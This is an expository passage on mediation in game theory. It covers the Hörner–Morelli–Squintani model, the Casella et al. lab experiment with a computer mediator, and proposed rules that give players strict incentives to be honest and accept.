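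Even the good advice hardly raised average payoffs, from 5.39 without advice to 5.44. Players would have earned 6.33 if everyone had obeyed. The experiment didn't test honesty, because the players had no private information to report. Participants also knew how the experimenters drew the recommendations, whereas users of a routing app usually have to guess.

Showing people how earlier advice has performed can reduce their doubts about what other people will do. In *An Experimental Study on Learning Correlated Equilibrium in Routing Games* (2022), participants received private route recommendations from an obedient policy. They also saw a rating based on earlier participants' experience, and travel time forecasts that assumed more people would follow the advice when the rating was higher. In the long run, their choices were highly consistent with the recommendations. This evidence is for advice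 that comes with a track record, and people might not follow the same recommendations without one.

### A mediator who can only propose a settlement

Testing honesty and obedience together requires a game in which players have private information they might misreport. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) models two sides in a dispute over something worth 1. Each side is strong with probability q and weak otherwise, and only that side knows which it is. War reduces the total value to θ. If they fight, two sides of equal strength expect θ/2 each, while a strong side expects pθ against a weak one. Because pθ is more than 1/2, a strong side would rather fight a weak one than split equally.

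Each side privately reports its strength to a mediator, who either proposes a split or walks out. War follows if the mediator walks out or either side rejects the proposal. The mediator has no money, no outside information and no power to enforce a settlement, but can commit in advance to a rule for what to propose and when to walk out.

The mediator has to walk out sometimes because weak sides would otherwise claim to be strong to get a larger share. The mediator also has to hide some of what it learns. A strong side that knows its opponent is weak will reject anything below pθ. But if the mediator sometimes proposes an equal split when one side is strong and the other is weak, a strong side that hears this proposal can't tell whether its opponent is also strong, and it may accept because fighting another strong side would bring only θ/2.

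Hörner and colleagues prove that the best mediator achieves the same probability of peace as the best arbitrator, who could enforce a settlement once both sides had agreed to take part. In some cases, the mediator must also deter a double deviation, in which a strong side claims to be weak and then attacks if it learns from the proposal that its opponent is weak. The mediator does this by sometimes proposing unequal splits to two weak sides.

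### Testing the mediator

Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, tested this model with 144 participants. The two sides disputed 100 points. War left 70, which a strong player took entirely from a weak one and players of equal strength shared equally. A computer mediator followed the best rule for the probability of being strong, which was 1/2 in half of the sessions and 1/3 in the others:

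| Reports | Rule when q = 1/2 | Rule when q = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both weak | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | 70–30 with probability 5/8, otherwise 50–50 | 70–30 with probability 3/4, otherwise walks out |
| Both strong | 50–50 with probability 1/2, otherwise walks out | Walks out |
| Probability of peace if all are honest and accept | 87.5% | 77.8% |

When q is 1/2, the important conditions all hold with equality. A weak player expects 43.75 whether they report honestly or claim to be strong. An honest strong player who is offered 50 believes that the opponent is weak with probability 3/7, so war is worth 3/7 · 70 + 4/7 · 35 = 50, the same as the offer. A strong player who claims to be weak and then rejects every proposal expects 52.5, the same as from reporting honestly and accepting.

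The rule stayed on the screen throughout the 20 rounds with the computer mediator. The same people also played 20 rounds in which they sent messages directly to each other and then made demands, and 20 rounds with another participant as the mediator. Everyone could choose to send no message.

| | Direct messages | Human mediator | Computer mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak players who reported being weak, q = 1/2 | 31% | 38% | 57% |
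| Weak players who reported being weak, q = 1/3 | 30% | 49% | 64% |
| Peace, q = 1/2 | 57% | 50% | 55% |
| Peace, q = 1/3 | 49% | 40% | 46% |

The computer mediator made weak players much more honest, as the theory predicts, but it did not increase the frequency of peace. The human mediators did worst, but they were untrained, announced no rule and had no reputation to protect, so the experiment can't separate the effects of weaker commitment and inexperience.

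### Why more honesty did not bring more peace

When q was 1/2, honest strong players rejected more than a third of the 50–50 proposals they received. Casella and colleagues trace this to the zero margin. If one weak player in ten claims to be strong, a strong player offered 50 is slightly more likely to be facing a weak one, and war is worth about 50.3. Even this small difference gives strong players a reason to reject. Accepting 50 helps a strong player only if the opponent is also strong and accepts too, so once other strong players start to reject, accepting gains nothing. Casella and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium with even a little lying, honest strong players reject every 50–50 proposal.

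Rejecting these proposals is also an equilibrium when everybody is honest. The probability of peace then falls from 87.5% to 56.25%. Strong players expect a payoff of 52.5 in both equilibria, so they have no selfish reason to prefer the more peaceful one. Rejection lowers weak players' expected payoff from 43.75 to about 34.4.

When q was 1/3, the mediator's proposals revealed the opponent's report, so a small amount of lying did not have this effect. But strong players lied more often, and those who claimed to be weak then rejected more than 80% of the 50–50 proposals they received. This double deviation does not lower a strong player's payoff, because an honest strong player gets 70 against a weak opponent and 35 against a strong one, the same as from war. But the lie prevents some 70–30 settlements and so causes wars that honesty would have avoided. Casella and colleagues suggest that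 some players may have wanted to decide for themselves whether to fight.

Given how the others actually behaved, more than 90% of participants lost less than 5% of the best possible payoff through their choices as strong players, and 64% did so as weak players. So they were not choosing at random, but even choices that lost each player little were enough to cause many more wars.

### Leaving a margin in the constraints

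Casella and colleagues propose testing a mediator whose rule makes honesty and acceptance strictly better than the alternatives. As a starting point, their paper gives the best rule that hides nothing when q is 1/2. The mediator always proposes 70–30 when the reports differ and 50–50 when both are weak. When both are strong, it proposes 50–50 with probability 1/5 and otherwise walks out. The predicted probability of peace is 80%. If everyone else is honest and accepts, a strong player who is offered 50 now gains 15 by accepting. Accepting is still best even if up to three quarters of weak players lie, as long as strong players are honest and accept too.

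Weak players are still indifferent between lying and honesty under this rule. Lowering the probability of 1/5 to 1/10 gives both types a strict reason to be honest:

| Plan | Weak player | Strong player |
|---|---|---|
| Report honestly and accept | 40.00 | 53.25 |
| Best alternative that involves lying | 37.50 | 52.50 |

The predicted probability of peace falls to 77.5%, ten percentage points below the theoretical best. If strong players rejected every 50–50 proposal anyway, it would still be 75%, so the choice of equilibrium matters much less than before.

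These figures still depend on weak players responding to the incentive. If 40% of them continued to claim to be strong, the mediator would walk out of about 44% of disputes, and peace would be no more common than in the experiment. Lying would then lose a weak player about 5 points instead of 2.5, which should discourage it. But many weak players lied in the experiment when q was 1/2, even though honesty and acceptance were already their best reply to how others behaved, so adding a margin to the constraints increases the loss from a mistake but doesn't ensure that people notice it.

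Some evidence suggests that a mediator can help without following the theoretically best rule. Casella and colleagues describe an experiment by Blume, Lai and Lim (2019), *Mediated Talk*, in which only one player had private information and the mediator's rule was deliberately suboptimal. Mediation made that player more honest and moderately raised payoffs. The game was too different from the conflict experiment to show whether the choice of rule explains the better result. In *When Does Mediation Work?*, Brunetti, Ferreira and Tarroux say that causal evidence on when and why mediation succeeds is still limited. They use a new experiment to study when a neutral mediator makes bargaining between two people fairer and more efficient.
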